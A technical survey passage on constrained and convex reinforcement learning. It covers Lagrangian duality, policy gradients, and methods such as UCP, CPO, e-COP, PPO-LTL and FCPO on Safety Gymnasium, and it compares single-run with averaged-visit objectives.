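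Ma and colleagues' example has two states. The agent earns reward in the first and must spend enough time in the second to meet a requirement. One action keeps it in the first state, and the other moves it to the second with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, after which it returns. A high probability of moving is worst for the reward, and a low one is worst for the requirement. They report a gap of 21/22 with a requirement of 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. With a feasible requirement of 1/9, their formulas give a best reward of 1.7 and a dual value of about 1.727, which is a much smaller gap.

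The history-based formula for $\bar\pi$ shows why this fails. When the objective and constraints are sums and the dynamics are known, a memoryless policy can reproduce the visit frequencies of a mixture. But the weights it needs depend on the transition probabilities, so there may be no single memoryless policy with the right weights for every possible environment. The formula for $\bar\pi$ contains only the probabilities of the agent's own actions, so it reproduces the mixture under any dynamics. In this example, drawing one of the two deterministic policies with equal probability before each run meets the requirement and earns 1.727.

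Zhang and colleagues use such draws to prove that robust problems have no duality gap under Slater's condition. Finding the best policy for a given multiplier is still difficult, because the reward and the constraint may have different worst cases. They solve this for one kind of uncertainty, in which the next state follows the expected probabilities except for a fixed chance that it could be any state. For general uncertainty, they prove that the usual method of repeatedly choosing the best-looking action in each state cannot work.

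## Learning algorithms and their results

Once the multipliers are fixed, the constrained problem becomes finding the policy with the highest average value of a single trajectory function. We can compare the van's policies by hand, but for a robot with continuous readings and a neural-network policy, an algorithm has to estimate from sampled runs which changes to the policy would raise that average.

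### A gradient for any trajectory function

Let $\theta$ be the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ the action probabilities it produces. With one constraint and a multiplier $\lambda$, the function to maximise is $W(\tau) = F(\tau) - \lambda G(\tau)$, and its average is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau) W(\tau)$. The gradient of $J$ is the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises this average fastest. Since $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta \nabla \log P_\theta$,

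$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, W(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) = E\big[W(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of a run is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P_\theta(\tau) = \log \mu(s_0) + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) + \sum_t \log p_t(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Only the middle terms contain $\theta$, so the environment's probabilities drop out:

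$$\nabla J(\theta) = E\left[W(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right].$$

This is the score-function gradient, named after the statistical term for $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. The derivation doesn't use the Markov property, since the transition probabilities would drop out even if the next state depended on the whole history. $W$ need not split into per-step terms or be differentiable, so it can include a temporal-logic formula or a classifier's output. The algorithm only has to run the policy and evaluate $W$ on the finished trajectories.

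The policy class still limits what a gradient method can find. In the same-direction task, a memoryless agent that goes left with probability $p$ at the first step and $q$ at the second moves in the same direction twice with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. The derivatives with respect to $p$ and $q$ are $2q - 1$ and $2p - 1$. Both are zero when $p = q = 1/2$, so the gradient gives no direction for improvement. If the second probability can depend on the first action, the gradient at this point is not zero, and following it makes the agent more likely to repeat its first action.

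### Reducing the noise

Gradient estimates from single runs are correct on average but can be extremely noisy. Suppose one parameter controls the same fair coin flip at each of 100 steps, and each flip contributes $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ to the sum. The sum has mean zero and standard deviation 5. If every run scores about 1,000, a typical single-run estimate is about 5,000 in size, even if the actions barely affect the score. Averaging 10,000 runs still leaves an error of about 50.

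The algorithm can subtract from $W$ any quantity $b_t(h_t)$ that depends only on what happened before the action. This leaves the gradient unchanged on average, because

$$E\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, b_t(h_t)\big] = E\Big[b_t(h_t)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)\Big] = 0.$$

The probabilities in the last sum always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. In the coin example, subtracting 1,000 removes nearly all the noise.

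The score of the prefix, the part of the run before the action, is one such quantity. If the score is an ordinary sum of rewards, subtracting the prefix's score removes the rewards already collected. For a general trajectory function, the algorithm can subtract the provisional score $\Phi_t$, which leaves the telescoping rewards from step $t$ onwards, though these may still depend on the past.

The expected final score given the history, $V(h_t) = E[W(\tau) \mid h_t]$, usually removes more noise. The difference $W(\tau) - V(h_t)$ shows whether the run went better or worse than expected from that point. Its average for a given action is called that action's advantage.

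Subtracting a baseline doesn't help much when violations are rare. If 1% of runs exceed a limit, about 37% of batches of 100 runs contain no violation, and those batches provide no information about which actions cause violations.

### Why a critic needs the memory

A critic is a network that learns from recorded runs to estimate either $V$ or the value of each action. If the algorithm only subtracts the critic's estimate from the score of a run, a poor critic adds noise but no bias. Many algorithms instead use the estimate in place of the score from the rest of the run, so the critic's errors bias the direction of the update.

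Suppose the van driver always starts fast, and exceeding the wear limit reduces the reward by 6 units. A critic given only the step number averages over the two gauge readings. It estimates that a second fast step breaks the limit a quarter of the time and is worth $3 - 6 \cdot \tfrac14 = 1.5$, which is more than the 1 unit from going slow, so the driver goes fast twice. A critic that is also given the wear values a fast step at $3$ when wear is 0 and at $3 - 6 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0$ when wear is 2, so the driver goes fast in the first case and slow in the second. The critic therefore needs the augmented state $(s_t, z_t)$, even though the whole-run gradient does not.

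### The training loop

The standard algorithm alternates between improving the policy while the multipliers are held fixed and adjusting the multipliers. It is called a primal-dual method because the policy is the primal variable and the multipliers are the dual variables.

1. Choose a memory $z_t$, a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t, z_t)$, starting multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$, a step size $\alpha$ for the policy and a smaller one, $\beta$, for the multipliers.
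2. Run the current policy $N$ times, updating the memory at every step.
3. Score each finished run with $F$ and with every $G_i$.
4. Train one critic for $F$ and one for each $G_i$, all with $(s_t, z_t)$ as input.
5. Estimate the advantages of each recorded action and combine them: $\hat A_t = \hat A^F_t - \sum_i \lambda_i \hat A^{G_i}_t$.
6. Update the policy: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \frac1N \sum_{n} \sum_t \hat A_{n,t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_{n,t} \mid s_{n,t}, z_{n,t})$.
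7. Update each multiplier: $\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\; \lambda_i + \beta\left(\frac1N \sum_n G_i(\tau_n) - d_i\right)\right\}$.
8. Return to step 2 until rewards and costs settle, then freeze a policy and test it on new runs.

Separate critics keep the estimates of $F$ and $G_i$ usable when the multipliers change. The multiplier update is noisy. If a policy breaks a limit in 10% of runs, the share of runs that break it in a batch of 100 has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the multiplier moves up and down even when the policy is right.

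This loop may fail even without a duality gap. The duality argument requires the best policy at each multiplier, but gradient steps on a neural network may stop at a policy that is only locally best.

### Utility-constrained policies

Moghimi and Ávila Pires built a practical version of this loop, called utility-constrained policies (UCP), for the utility constraints that Kadota and colleagues had studied in 2006. Let $R_t$ be the vector of discounted rewards and costs from step $t$ onwards. UCP adds a starting stock $Z_0$, which the designer chooses:

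$$\max_\pi E[f(Z_0 + R_0)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[g(Z_0 + R_0)] \le 0.$$

For a cost budget $b$, the cost component of $Z_0$ is $-b$. In the experiments, $f$ is the total reward and $g$ is the positive part of the cost, so the constraint limits the expected excess over the budget.

The agent sees the stock along with the state. If $x_{t+1}$ is the vector of reward and cost received after step $t$, the stock follows the recursion

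$$Z_{t+1} = \frac{Z_t + x_{t+1}}{\gamma}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad Z_0 + R_0 = \gamma^t (Z_t + R_t).$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ puts past and future amounts in the same units. When all amounts double, the total reward and the excess both double, so the factor $\gamma^t$ does not change which action is best. A policy that depends only on the state and the stock can therefore be optimal for a given multiplier. The theorem behind this also requires the utility to be continuous. The indicator for a chance constraint jumps at the limit, and dynamic programming cannot optimise it in the infinite-horizon discounted setting, though it can in the finite, undiscounted van problem.

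The trained agents track the plain total, $\bar Z_{t+1} = \bar Z_t + x_{t+1}$, instead of using this recursion. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the original recursion would turn a cost of 10 at the start of a 1,000-step run into about 27 by the end. The plain total also matches the benchmark, which limits undiscounted cost. The version with the discounted stock performed much worse. However, no theorem covers the version with the plain total, because it combines undiscounted past costs with discounted future ones.

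An ordinary critic estimates only the average future cost, which is not enough to calculate the expected excess over the budget. Suppose 10 units of budget remain, and the future cost will be 40 with probability 0.2 and zero otherwise. The average cost, 8, is within the budget, but the expected excess is $0.2 \times 30 = 6$. UCP therefore uses a distributional critic, which estimates 100 evenly spaced quantiles of the future cost and another 100 of the future reward. To learn the 90% quantile, for example, it penalises underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, so the estimate settles where 90% of outcomes are lower. To estimate the expected excess, UCP adds the current stock to each cost quantile, takes the positive part and averages the results.

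The policy update comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), which shifts actions in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. UCP replaces the usual estimate with the expected utility of reward minus $\lambda$ times the expected excess. Because the update uses the critic rather than scores of whole runs, it depends on the stock holding enough information about the run so far.

UCP draws a new budget between 0 and 30 for each training run and keeps a separate multiplier $\lambda_b$ for each of 31 budgets:

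$$\lambda_b \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda_b + \eta\,(\text{average excess over } b - \epsilon)\}.$$

Excess is never negative, so with a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0$, a multiplier that rose too high early in training could never fall. A tolerance of one millionth is enough to let it fall when a batch has no excess. In CarGoal1, a task in which a simulated car must reach goals while avoiding hazards, this tolerance raised the reward at a budget of 0 from 13.3 to 26.2. Using only four multipliers instead of all 31 reduced the reward at a budget of 5 from 30.1 to 0.1.

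After training, the designer sets the budget by choosing the starting stock. The same CarGoal1 policies earned rewards of 26.2, 30.1, 32.2 and 33.3 at budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25, with average costs of 1.5, 2.2, 6.4 and 11.0. Raising the budget from 5 to 25 adds only about 3 units of reward. At a budget of 0, any cost is a violation, so the average cost of 1.5 shows that the policies do not always stay within the budget.

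### What UCP achieved on Safety Gymnasium

Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested UCP on 22 Safety Gymnasium tasks with the usual limit of 25 on average cost. They trained five policies per task from different random seeds and ran each for 1,000 episodes. The seven baselines combined three common algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), SAC and TD3, with multipliers, early termination or a penalty for using the budget. UCP earned more reward than every baseline in all 16 navigation tasks and matched or beat them in the six velocity tasks, where a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. In the velocity tasks, however, they picked the best of four budgets for UCP after training, an option most baselines did not have.

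On CarGoal1, UCP earned 33.3, while the best baseline within the limit earned 18.7. Variants of UCP show where the improvement came from:

| Variant | Constraint limits | Sees cost so far | Trained for | Reward | Average cost | Runs over 25 | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP | expected excess | yes | all budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| UCP-NR | expected excess | yes | budget of 25 | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
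| UCP-Mean | average cost | yes | all budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| UCP-NR-Mean | average cost | yes | budget of 25 | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| UCP-NA | average cost | no | budget of 25 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

UCP-NA has neither a stock nor a risk-sensitive constraint, yet it earned more reward than UCP and almost twice as much as the best baseline. Most of the gain in reward on this task therefore comes from standard components, such as the distributional critic, and from ten-step value estimates.

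The risk-sensitive constraint mainly improved safety. UCP's average cost was below 25 in all 16 navigation tasks, while UCP-NA's was above 25 in 11 of them. In the 12 navigation tasks other than the Circle tasks, UCP exceeded the budget in 8% to 21% of runs, compared with 28% to 52% for the three variants that limit average cost.

UCP still did not meet its own constraint. On CarGoal1, its expected excess was about 0.6, or 600,000 times the tolerance. UCP-NR came closer, at about 0.06, but it must be trained separately for each budget and earned less reward.

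In the velocity tasks, by contrast, UCP's four-legged Ant robot exceeded the limit in 39.5% of runs at a budget of 25, but those runs had an average cost of only 27.6. Agents in these tasks tended to run too fast until they had used up the budget, then slow down. For Ant, a budget of 0 gave a lower average cost and a higher reward. Such settings are easy to find because changing the budget requires no retraining.

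Moghimi and Ávila Pires also gave each type of cost its own stock, critic and multiplier. On a harder navigation task with hazards and fragile vases, this version, with a budget of 15 for each of three costs, achieved a reward of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. Ordinary UCP achieved a reward of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2.

### Penalties only for runs that violate

A simpler approach changes the reward and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. Sauté RL, a 2022 method, adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the reward with a large fixed penalty at every step after the budget runs out. The penalty does not depend on the size of the violation, so the agent learns little about how to reduce it. In the UCP comparison, Sauté RL's average cost exceeded 25 in six of the 16 navigation tasks, even though it is designed to satisfy the limit in every run.

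Hao Jiang, Tien Mai and colleagues made the penalty depend on the cost in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (2024). In the account by Moghimi and Ávila Pires, the agent pays nothing while the total cost is within the budget. At the step that breaks the budget, it pays $\lambda$ times the entire cost so far, and from then on it pays $\lambda$ times each new cost. The method scales the penalties to cancel the discounting, so when costs are never negative, the total penalty for a run is

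$$\lambda\, G(\tau) \text{ if } G(\tau) > d, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

For the van, going fast twice has a penalty of $4\lambda$ in a quarter of runs, so its value is $6 - \lambda$. Obeying the gauge has a value of 5, so it is better whenever $\lambda$ is above 1. In any finite problem where some policy stays within the limit in every run, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the best policy do so. Jiang and colleagues claim that smaller values of $\lambda$ can handle softer constraints, such as limits on average cost or CVaR.

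With a budget of 25, the Jiang penalty is zero for a run with a total cost of 25 but $26\lambda$ for a run with a total cost of 26, while the UCP penalty for the second run is only $\lambda$. The critic has to learn this jump, and its estimates go out of date whenever $\lambda$ changes because reward and penalty are combined in one signal. It is unclear whether this matters much in practice, since the UCP experiments did not use the Jiang penalty as a baseline.

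### Limiting the size of each update

Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward, while keeping the estimated cost within the budget and the new policy within a trust region around the old one. The size of this region is set by a limit $\epsilon$ on the KL divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.

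The trust region is necessary because the estimates come from states that the old policy visited. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restate CPO's bounds on the resulting error. If the estimated cost meets the limit, the true discounted cost exceeds it by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

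where $\delta$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is about $1{,}400\,\delta$. The bound proves that sufficiently small updates are nearly safe, but at ordinary step sizes it allows violations far above most limits. In tests by Sun and colleagues, CPO's average cost was over the limit of 25 in both Goal tasks, at 26.5 and 30.3.

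CPO assumes an infinite horizon with discounting. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *e-COP*, developed a method for finite runs, in which the policy can differ from step to step. It relies on an exact formula for the difference between two policies:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') = \sum_{t} E^{\pi}\big[A^{\pi'}_t(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

Here $A^{\pi'}_t$ is the advantage of an action if $\pi'$ controls all later steps. The formula also holds for trajectory functions if the history, or an adequate memory, replaces the state. For any run of $\pi$, the step-to-step changes in $V^{\pi'}(h_t)$ add up to $W(\tau) - V^{\pi'}(h_0)$, and averaging over runs gives the result. For example, suppose $\pi'$ follows the van's gauge and $\pi$ goes fast twice. The two policies differ only when wear is 2, which happens half the time, and going fast then earns 2 more. The formula gives a difference of $\tfrac12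 \times 2 = 1$, which matches the rewards of 6 for $\pi$ and 5 for $\pi'$.

The average in this formula is over runs of the new policy, which the algorithm has not yet collected. The practical version reweights the old policy's actions and, as in PPO, clips the ratio of new to old probabilities so that a single update has little to gain from a large change. It also adds a penalty for each constraint:

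$$\frac{\beta}{2}\max\left\{0,\; \Psi + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right\}^2,$$

where $\Psi$ is the predicted amount by which the policy exceeds the limit. If $\lambda = 2$ and $\beta = 10$, the penalty begins when the predicted cost is 0.2 below the limit. The price per unit of cost rises smoothly to 2 at the limit and 3 at 0.1 above it, which reduces the abrupt changes in behaviour that occur when a penalty switches on only after a violation.

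Agnihotri and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this loss has the same solutions as the original constrained problem. The proof covers the exact minimum, which a neural network may not reach. They report that e-COP was the best or close to the best of the methods they tested on Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, including CPO and PPO adapted to finite runs. Guin and Bhatnagar had published a policy-gradient method for finite-horizon constrained problems two years earlier, although Agnihotri and colleagues describe e-COP as the first policy optimisation algorithm for such problems. All the costs in e-COP are sums over steps, so a designer must add memory to the state before using e-COP with other trajectory functions.

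### Temporal-logic costs inside PPO

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses automata to provide that memory. For each rule, written in linear temporal logic (LTL), its PPO-LTL method adds an automaton's state to the agent's state. A transition that breaks a rule produces a cost, and more serious rules have larger cost weights. PPO then uses the combined advantage from step 5 of the training loop, and the multipliers change as in step 7.

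The constraint limits the average weighted cost, not the probability of breaking a rule. Limiting that probability would require the switching flag from the section on memory.

Zhang and colleagues prove that training approaches a neighbourhood of a stationary point, where small changes to the policy and the multiplier bring no further improvement. This does not guarantee that the final policy satisfies the constraint, because the proof caps the multiplier, and a policy that violates the constraint can be stationary when the multiplier is at its cap. The neighbourhood is also large because, even with exact gradients and unlimited training, the bound on the remaining gradient includes a term proportional to the square root of the problem's largest possible gradient.

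The experiments used three random seeds. In ZonesEnv, where a robot moves between coloured zones in a prescribed order, two versions of PPO-LTL hit walls at rates of 4.3% and 4.7%, compared with 12.0% for a method that blocks unsafe actions and 3.7% for plain PPO. PPO with an ordinary cost constraint earned the most reward, 23.2 against about 18 for PPO-LTL, but Zhang and colleagues report that it heavily violated the temporal rules.

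In the CARLA driving simulator, the stricter version of PPO-LTL had a collision rate of 0.143, compared with 0.262 for plain PPO, with standard deviations of about 0.11 for both. However, the same table lists an average of 154 collisions for this version and 8 for plain PPO, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The looser version completed 23.6% of its routes, compared with 1.3% for plain PPO. A variant that penalised only collisions, with no temporal rules, completed 26.9%, but its results varied widely between seeds. With only three seeds and so much variation, the driving results do not establish that the temporal rules caused the improvement. Monitoring the rules added little to training time, about 4% in ZonesEnv and less than 1% in CARLA.

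### Recovering from an infeasible policy

Training often starts with a policy that breaks the constraints, and a noisy update can later make a feasible policy infeasible. In CPO, as in Tangri and Calliess's method, a single update may then be unable to reach a feasible policy, and the algorithm has to switch to a separate recovery rule. For example, a driver might exceed the wear limit in 25% of runs when only 10% is allowed, while one update can lower that rate by at most 3 percentage points.

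The primal-dual loop has a valid update from any policy, but it can adapt slowly. If the multiplier starts at 0, the step size is 1, and the violation rate stays 15 percentage points above the limit, the multiplier rises by 0.15 per update and takes 27 updates to pass 4, the value at which obeying the van's gauge becomes worthwhile.

Sun and colleagues propose feasible constraint policy optimisation (FCPO), which keeps the trust region but replaces the strict limits with a penalty on the violation:

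$$\max_\pi \; \hat J_F(\pi) - \sigma \sum_i \max\{0,\; \hat J_{G_i}(\pi) - d_i\},$$

where the hats mark estimates based on the current policy. Every policy in the trust region is now a candidate. If the van driver can improve by only 3 points, the update improves by up to 3 points and the next one continues from there.

This is called an exact penalty, because a finite $\sigma$ gives the same solution as the original constraint. For the van, let $z$ be the probability of going fast after wear of 2. The penalised reward is

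$$5 + z - \sigma \max\left\{0,\; \frac{z}{4} - 0.1\right\}.$$

When $\sigma$ is above 4, the penalized objective is highest at $z = 0.4$, the best feasible policy, but when $\sigma$ is below 4 it is highest at $z = 1$, which exceeds the limit. The exact penalty is zero below the limit, so a large enough $\sigma$ gives the objective a sharp peak at $z = 0.4$ instead of the tie between policies that the ordinary Lagrangian has at a multiplier of 4.

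Sun and colleagues prove three properties for a version that uses exact estimates, a sufficiently large $\sigma$ and allowances for the worst-case error of each update. The penalised objective never gets worse. A feasible policy stays feasible while its reward improves. The total violation never increases, whatever the starting policy. This third property does not limit how many updates recovery takes, and the policy could still stall before becoming feasible. With several constraints, one violation may grow while another shrinks by more.

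The practical algorithm drops the worst-case allowances because they would make updates tiny. It uses PPO's clipping, and each update changes the policy, then the amount of violation it tolerates, and finally a multiplier based on the remaining mismatch. The effective weight on the constraint therefore depends on past violations, the current violation and the predicted change, much as in a feedback controller. The three guarantees do not cover this version.

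On eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, FCPO had the highest average reward in every task and an average cost below 25 in six. On a swimming task its reward was 147, compared with 45 for the next best method. The two tasks with an average cost above 25 were the Goal tasks, at 29.8 and 31.4. Sun and colleagues varied the penalty $\sigma$ from 5 to 40, and the average cost in both Goal tasks stayed above 25 at every setting. In theory, a large enough penalty restores feasibility, so the failure probably lies in the estimates or the optimisation, unless even 40 was too small.

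Two details weaken these comparisons. Each final score comes from a single trained policy, evaluated with ten random seeds, so the variation in the table does not reflect differences between training runs. Sun and colleagues also trained randomised policies but evaluated them with the randomness switched off, which on one task raised the reward from about 47 to 96. Because removing the randomness can change behaviour that much, the costs measured for the randomised policy during training do not establish that the deterministic policy is feasible, or vice versa for the costs measured in the final evaluation.

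## One run or the average of many runs

The learning algorithms in the previous section score each run and then average the scores. Research on exploration and imitation often averages the runs first and then scores the average. The order can change which policy is best, and a policy whose average run meets a limit may break that limit in every individual run.

### Scoring visits

These objectives depend on how often the agent visits each state. For a run $\tau$ of $H$ steps, let

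$$d_\tau(s) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbf{1}[s_t = s]$$

be the fraction of steps spent in state $s$, and let $d^\pi = E^\pi[d_\tau]$ be its average over runs. An agent that explores might maximise the entropy of its visits,

$$f(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s),$$

which is highest when it spends equal time everywhere. An agent that imitates a demonstrator might minimise the KL divergence between its own visits and the demonstrator's. Researchers call this field convex reinforcement learning when $f$ is concave and the agent maximises it, or convex and the agent minimises it. They also speak of "general utilities", although these are functions of visit frequencies and not of total reward, as in the work of Kadota and colleagues.

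Most of the literature optimises $f(E^\pi[d_\tau])$, which averages the visits over runs and then scores that average. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials*, call this the infinite-trials objective, because the pooled visits converge to their expected value only as the number of runs goes to infinity. Their single-trial objective, $E^\pi[f(d_\tau)]$, scores each run separately and then averages the scores.

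Only $E^\pi[f(d_\tau)]$ is the expected value of a trajectory function, $F(\tau) = f(d_\tau)$. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) converts this objective into an ordinary reward by using the end-of-run reward described earlier, with the full history as memory.

When $f$ is entropy, no trajectory function has an expected value equal to $f(E^\pi[d_\tau])$ for every policy $\pi$. If an agent flips a fair coin before each run to choose between two policies, the expected value of any trajectory function is the average of its expected values under the two. Always staying in the left of two rooms gives an entropy of 0, as does always staying in the right one, so a matching trajectory function would have an expected value of 0 under the coin flip. But the coin flip splits the average visits evenly between the rooms, which gives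 an entropy of $\ln 2$, about 0.693.

When $f$ is concave, Jensen's inequality relates the two scores:

$$f(E^\pi[d_\tau]) \ge E^\pi[f(d_\tau)].$$

They are equal when $f$ is linear, which is why the distinction never arises for ordinary sums of rewards.

### Two rooms and two steps

Suppose an agent spends two steps in a two-room building and chooses its room at each step. It might flip a coin once to choose a room and stay there, visit one room and then the other, or flip a coin at each step.

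| Policy | Average entropy of one run | Average entropy of two runs pooled | Entropy of the average visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a room and stay | 0 | 0.347 | 0.693 |
| Fresh coin at each step | 0.347 | 0.541 | 0.693 |
| Alternate | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

An agent that stays sees one room per run, so every run has zero entropy. With fresh coins, half of the runs cover both rooms, so the average entropy per run is $\tfrac12 \times 0.693 = 0.347$. The entropy of the average visits is the same for all three policies, because each policy visits each room half the time on average.

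If engineers pool the records of thousands of runs to train a model, they care about the average visits. Mutti and colleagues give the opposite example of a trading strategy that is trained on many simulated markets but then trades in only one real market.

When a score pools a few runs, it also matters whether the agent can coordinate them. An agent that remembers its first run can stay in the left room on that run and in the right room on the next, which raises the pooled entropy from the staying policy's 0.347 to 0.693. Mutti and colleagues show that runs in sequence are equivalent to one long run, and parallel runs to a single run of a larger system if the agents can communicate. Without communication, the agents may need to randomise. For example, if two identical agents take one step each, any deterministic policy sends both to the same room, but choosing by coin flip sends them to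 different rooms half the time.

### The error from optimising the average

An algorithm that maximises the entropy of the average visits may return any of the three policies, so it can lose the whole 0.693 in a single run. Mutti and colleagues also give a general bound on this loss. Let $J_n(\pi)$ be the expected score of the pooled visits from $n$ runs, $\pi_n$ the policy that maximises it, and $\pi_\infty$ the policy that maximises the score of the average visits. Suppose that $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the total absolute difference between two visit distributions. With $S$ states, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

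$$|J_n(\pi_n) - J_n(\pi_\infty)| \le 4LH\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4H/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of runs halves the bound, but it is nearly uninformative for a single run. With $L = 1$, three states, six steps and $\delta = 0.05$, the single-run bound is about 146, although $f$ cannot vary by more than 2. Entropy has no finite $L$, because its slope grows without limit as a state's share of visits approaches zero. A designer has to compare the policies directly to find out what is lost in a particular problem.

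### When a single run needs memory

Memory cannot improve the score of the average visits, because the construction in the background section turns any history-dependent policy into a memoryless one with the same average visits. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, point out that this construction does not preserve the distribution of whole runs, on which the single-run score depends.

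In one example, an agent starts between two rooms with just enough steps to explore both. If it sees only its position, it has to choose at random each time it returns to the middle, and it may explore the same room twice. If it also sees the step number, it can avoid this by following a fixed plan, exploring the left room first and then the right. But a fixed plan is not enough if the starting position is random.

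Suppose a robot starts in the left or right room with equal probability, moves to a hall, and then chooses a room for its third and last step. A robot with memory chooses the room it has not visited. It spends a third of its time in each place, so every run has an entropy of $\ln 3$, or about 1.099. A memoryless robot cannot base its choice on where it started, so it returns to its starting room half the time, whatever odds it uses. Those runs have an entropy of 0.637, which lowers its average entropy per run to 0.868. If it chooses each room with equal probability, its average visits are even across the three places, so the entropy of the average visits, $f(E^\pi[d_\tau])$, is 1.099 for both robots.

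For the single-run objective, Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic history-dependent policy is always optimal. They also give an upper bound on the shortfall of the best memoryless policy. The shortfall depends on how much the optimal action varies among histories that lead to the same state at the same step. In the hall, the memoryless robot takes the wrong action half the time, and each wrong action lowers the objective by 0.462. Their upper bound is therefore 0.231, which equals the actual shortfall here.

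Single-run problems are also harder to solve. The average visits over many runs satisfy linear flow equations, so maximising a concave function of them is a convex program. But Mutti and colleagues prove that the single-run problem is NP-hard. This is plausible because, when a run has exactly as many steps as there are states, its entropy is highest if it visits every state once, and finding such a route is itself NP-hard.

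Their exact method adds the full history to the state, although this score depends only on the visit counts. With three states and six steps, there are 729 possible sequences of states but only 28 possible combinations of final counts. The number of combinations still grows quickly with the number of states.

Tree search chooses one action at a time instead of computing a complete policy. It simulates possible continuations of the history so far, chooses the next action, and searches again after the agent moves. This requires a simulator or a good model of the environment. Mutti and colleagues suggested this approach, and Santos, Sardinha and Melo developed it for infinite discounted runs in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025). They report that it outperformed the baselines they tested.

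Learning an unknown environment is less of an obstacle than planning in it. Mutti and colleagues show that if a planner could solve every single-run problem exactly, an existing algorithm's total shortfall over $K$ training runs would grow only in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, so the average shortfall per run would approach zero. The result requires the score to be a weighted sum of known features of the history.

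### Three small experiments

Mutti and colleagues compared policies optimised for a single run with policies optimised for visits averaged over many runs, using 1,000 runs on each of three small problems. In the exploration problem, with three states and six steps, the single-run policy always visited each state twice, which gives the maximum entropy of 1.099. The average-visit policy randomised its actions in all three states, so some of its runs visited the states unevenly.

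In the imitation problem, the demonstrator spent one third of the time in one state and two thirds in the other. Over 12 steps, the single-run policy matched these proportions exactly in every run, with four visits to the first state and eight to the second. The average-visit policy missed them in some runs. For comparison, an agent that chose its state independently at each step, with the demonstrator's frequencies as probabilities, would match them exactly in about 24% of runs.

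These two results measure how much performance is lost by optimising the average visits with a stationary policy. They do not isolate the value of memory, because the average-visit policies ignored the step number as well as the history. Moves in both problems are deterministic, so from a fixed start, a memoryless policy that follows a plan by step number could do as well as the single-run policy.

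The third problem has random transitions. Over five steps, an investor chooses between a safe asset with a reward of 1 and a risky one with a reward of 10, and may fall into a state with no reward. The score is the CVaR, the average of the worst 40% of total rewards. The single-run policy, which could react to losses, did significantly better. But CVaR depends on how totals vary across runs, so it fits the definition of a single-run score less well than entropy does.

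### Runs that never end

Mutti and colleagues suggested that the difference between the two scores disappears in infinite runs. In *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Santos, Sardinha and Melo show that this holds only under certain conditions.

Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms by a fair coin flip and can never leave. Its aim is to minimise $f(d) = \sum_s d(s)^2$, which is lowest when visits are even. In the long run, every single run scores 1, while the average visits score $\tfrac12$. If $K$ independent runs are pooled, the expected score is

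$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2K},$$

so ten runs score 0.55. For strongly convex objectives such as this one, Santos and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap that also falls as $1/K$. In this example, the bound is exact.

The gap between the two scores disappears for long-run averages if every stationary policy eventually settles into the same group of states in each of its runs and keeps revisiting them. All runs of a policy then have the same long-run visit frequencies, so the two scores are equal for any continuous, bounded $f$. With discounting, the gap can remain because early steps keep their weight however long the run continues. When Santos and colleagues added a small chance of jumping to any state, the gap closed for long-run averages but not for discounted visits.

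The long-run result may not help with runs of practical length. If a robot has a one in 1,000 chance of changing rooms at each step, it eventually divides its time evenly between the rooms, but in about nine out of ten runs of 100 steps it stays in one room.

### Limits on visits

The same distinction applies to constraints. Suppose neither room may take up more than 60% of the agent's time, so

$$g(d) = \max\{d(\text{left}), d(\text{right})\} - 0.6$$

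must be at most 0. The three policies from the two-room example give these values:

| Policy | $g(E^\pi[d_\tau])$ | $E^\pi[g(d_\tau)]$ | Runs that break the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
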